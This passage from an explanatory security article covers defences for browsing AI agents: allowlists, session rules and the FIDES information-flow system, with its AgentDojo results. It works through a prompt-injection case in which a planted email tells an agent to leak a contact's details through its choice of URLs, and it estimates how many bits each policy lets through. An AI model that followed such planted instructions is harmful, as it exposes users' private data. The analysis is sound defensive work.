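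Developers can limit an entry in a domain list to part of a site, such as `example.com/blog`. Anthropic recommends plain ASCII domain names because a Cyrillic "а" can make a different domain look identical to amazon.com. Someone who approves a list by reading it could easily miss the substitution.

How practical an allowlist is depends on the agent's job. An assistant that answers questions from a company's manuals may need only three hosts, so an allowlist suits it well. A research agent that visits dozens of domains for one question would need a list so long that it would probably include sites that store or forward data for strangers.

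### Session rules and information-flow control

A session rule applies the high-water mark to browsing. Once the agent has read something private, the software blocks outgoing requests or asks the user first. This stops the agent from leaking data through either the contents of an address or its choice of address, but it also stops harmless requests. After reading one email, the agent couldn't look up the weather without permission.

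Information-flow control tries to be more selective by labelling each piece of data. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system whose labels record who may read the data and whether it comes from a trusted source. When the agent combines two documents, the result carries the restrictions of both. If Anna, Ben and Carla may read one document and Ben, Carla and David the other, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both.

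Before a tool runs, ordinary software compares the data's labels with a policy, so the check doesn't depend on a model recognising an attack. One policy lets a tool send data only if every recipient is allowed to read it. Only an email's sender and recipients may read it, so the agent can't put text from Maria Silva's email into a request to a hotel. Another policy allows consequential actions only if no untrusted text has influenced them.

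Labels spread quickly because everything a model writes after reading one confidential email has to carry the email's label. FIDES therefore keeps sensitive or untrusted results out of the main model's input and stores them under a name, like a variable in a program. The model can pass that name to another tool without seeing the contents.

If a user asks the agent to post three emails to a colleague on Slack, the main model doesn't need to read them. It tells the mail tool to store them in a variable and the Slack tool to send that variable's contents. The policy can then check whether the colleague may read the emails. If the task needs some information from an email, a separate model without tools reads it and answers in a fixed format. FIDES can restrict this answer to yes or no, so at most one bit reaches the main model.

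This builds on Willison's "Dual LLM" idea, which separates a model that plans from one that reads untrusted text. Costa and colleagues describe CaMeL, a 2025 system by Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues, as using similar ideas with a planner that writes code.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks and 36 attack goals across four simulated workplaces. With OpenAI's GPT-4o and no policies, an ordinary agent carried out 152 attacks. With the policies on, no attack succeeded against the ordinary agent or FIDES. The share of ordinary tasks completed when nobody was attacking shows the cost:

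| System | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no policies | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with policies | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES with policies | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

The simple average across the four workplaces falls from 84% to 42% when the ordinary agent gets policies, and FIDES raises it to 50%. With o1, a stronger OpenAI model, FIDES beat the ordinary agent with policies by 16% on average. Both models are now old, and a newer one might handle the stored names better.

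Some failures were intended, because many banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy on untrusted text is meant to prevent. The figures therefore overstate how many tasks would fail under a rule against leaks alone. The policies also depend on correct labels. Costa and colleagues used an email's address lines to infer who could read it, but someone may have forwarded it since.

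FIDES guarantees what Costa and colleagues call "explicit secrecy", which covers data that moves directly into a request but not information an observer infers from the sequence of tool calls. For example, an address from a public search keeps its public label even after the agent has read a secret. If the secret determines which of four such addresses the agent opens, every request satisfies the policy on recipients, but the choice can still reveal two bits of the secret. The guarantee also doesn't cover timing or the size of network packets.

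Noninterference, a standard from 1982 under which requests can't depend on secrets at all, would give a stronger guarantee. Costa and colleagues judged it too restrictive, because it would essentially stop the agent from using any tool with publicly visible effects after a tool that may have read a secret. They note that a web search may have such effects, for instance by changing a site's analytics. For browsing, noninterference therefore amounts to the strict session rule.

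### One session under three policies

Suppose a user asks an agent to read an email from her hotel and then look up the cancellation terms on the hotel's website. Her mailbox also contains the email with Maria Silva's name and address, and another email contains an instruction to send them to an attacker. Without spaces and the comma, the name and address total 20 letters and digits. The mailbox might also hold a 40-character access key.

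The table estimates the most the attacker could learn, assuming the model follows the planted instruction perfectly. For the second policy, the attacker has a set of web pages that the rule already permits, and the agent can choose among them:

| Policy | Most that one request can carry | Requests needed for the name and address | Requests needed for the access key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads auto-approved | about 48,000 bits | 1 | 1 |
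| Known addresses only, 36 attacker pages | 5.2 bits | 20 | 47 |
| Known addresses only, 4,096 attacker pages | 12 bits | 9 | 20 |
| Session rule that blocks requests after the mail | nothing | not possible | not possible |

If the product approves every read automatically, the agent can copy several whole emails into one URL. Limiting URLs to 250 characters would reduce what each request could carry to about 1,300 bits, but the name, the address and the access key would still fit in one request.

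Under the known-addresses rule, the attacker needs a series of requests to pages unrelated to the hotel. A real model could lose track of the sequence over 47 steps, and a monitor could flag the pattern. A limit of five fetches would help more. Within that limit, the attacker would learn five letters with 36 pages, enough for "Maria", and a little over half of the name and address with 4,096 pages.

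The rule works less well for facts that the attacker can ask about in advance. For example, the attacker can use a planted email to tell the agent to open one page if the user is looking for a new job and another if not. The agent then leaks the answer in a single request that looks just like ordinary browsing.

Under the session rule, the attacker gets nothing from the mail, but the user doesn't get her answer either, because the agent also opens the hotel's website after reading the mail. If she named the hotel in her request, the agent could open the site first and read the mail afterwards. If the hotel's name appears only in the email, she has to approve the fetch. Combining the session rule with the known-addresses rule would make that decision easier, since the software could offer her only addresses that existed before the session.

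A label system like FIDES could avoid the prompt in some cases. If the user's company works with 16 hotels, a separate model could read the email and return one name from that list, and the software could open that hotel's cancellation page. The request would reveal at most four bits about the email. The hotel already knows about the booking, so it would learn little more than that someone is thinking of cancelling.

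The zero in the table assumes that the session rule covers every way data can leave, including images in the agent's reply and link previews in a chat app. If the agent saves Maria's address as a note, the rule must also apply from the start of the next session. Otherwise, the agent could put the address in a request without opening the mailbox again.
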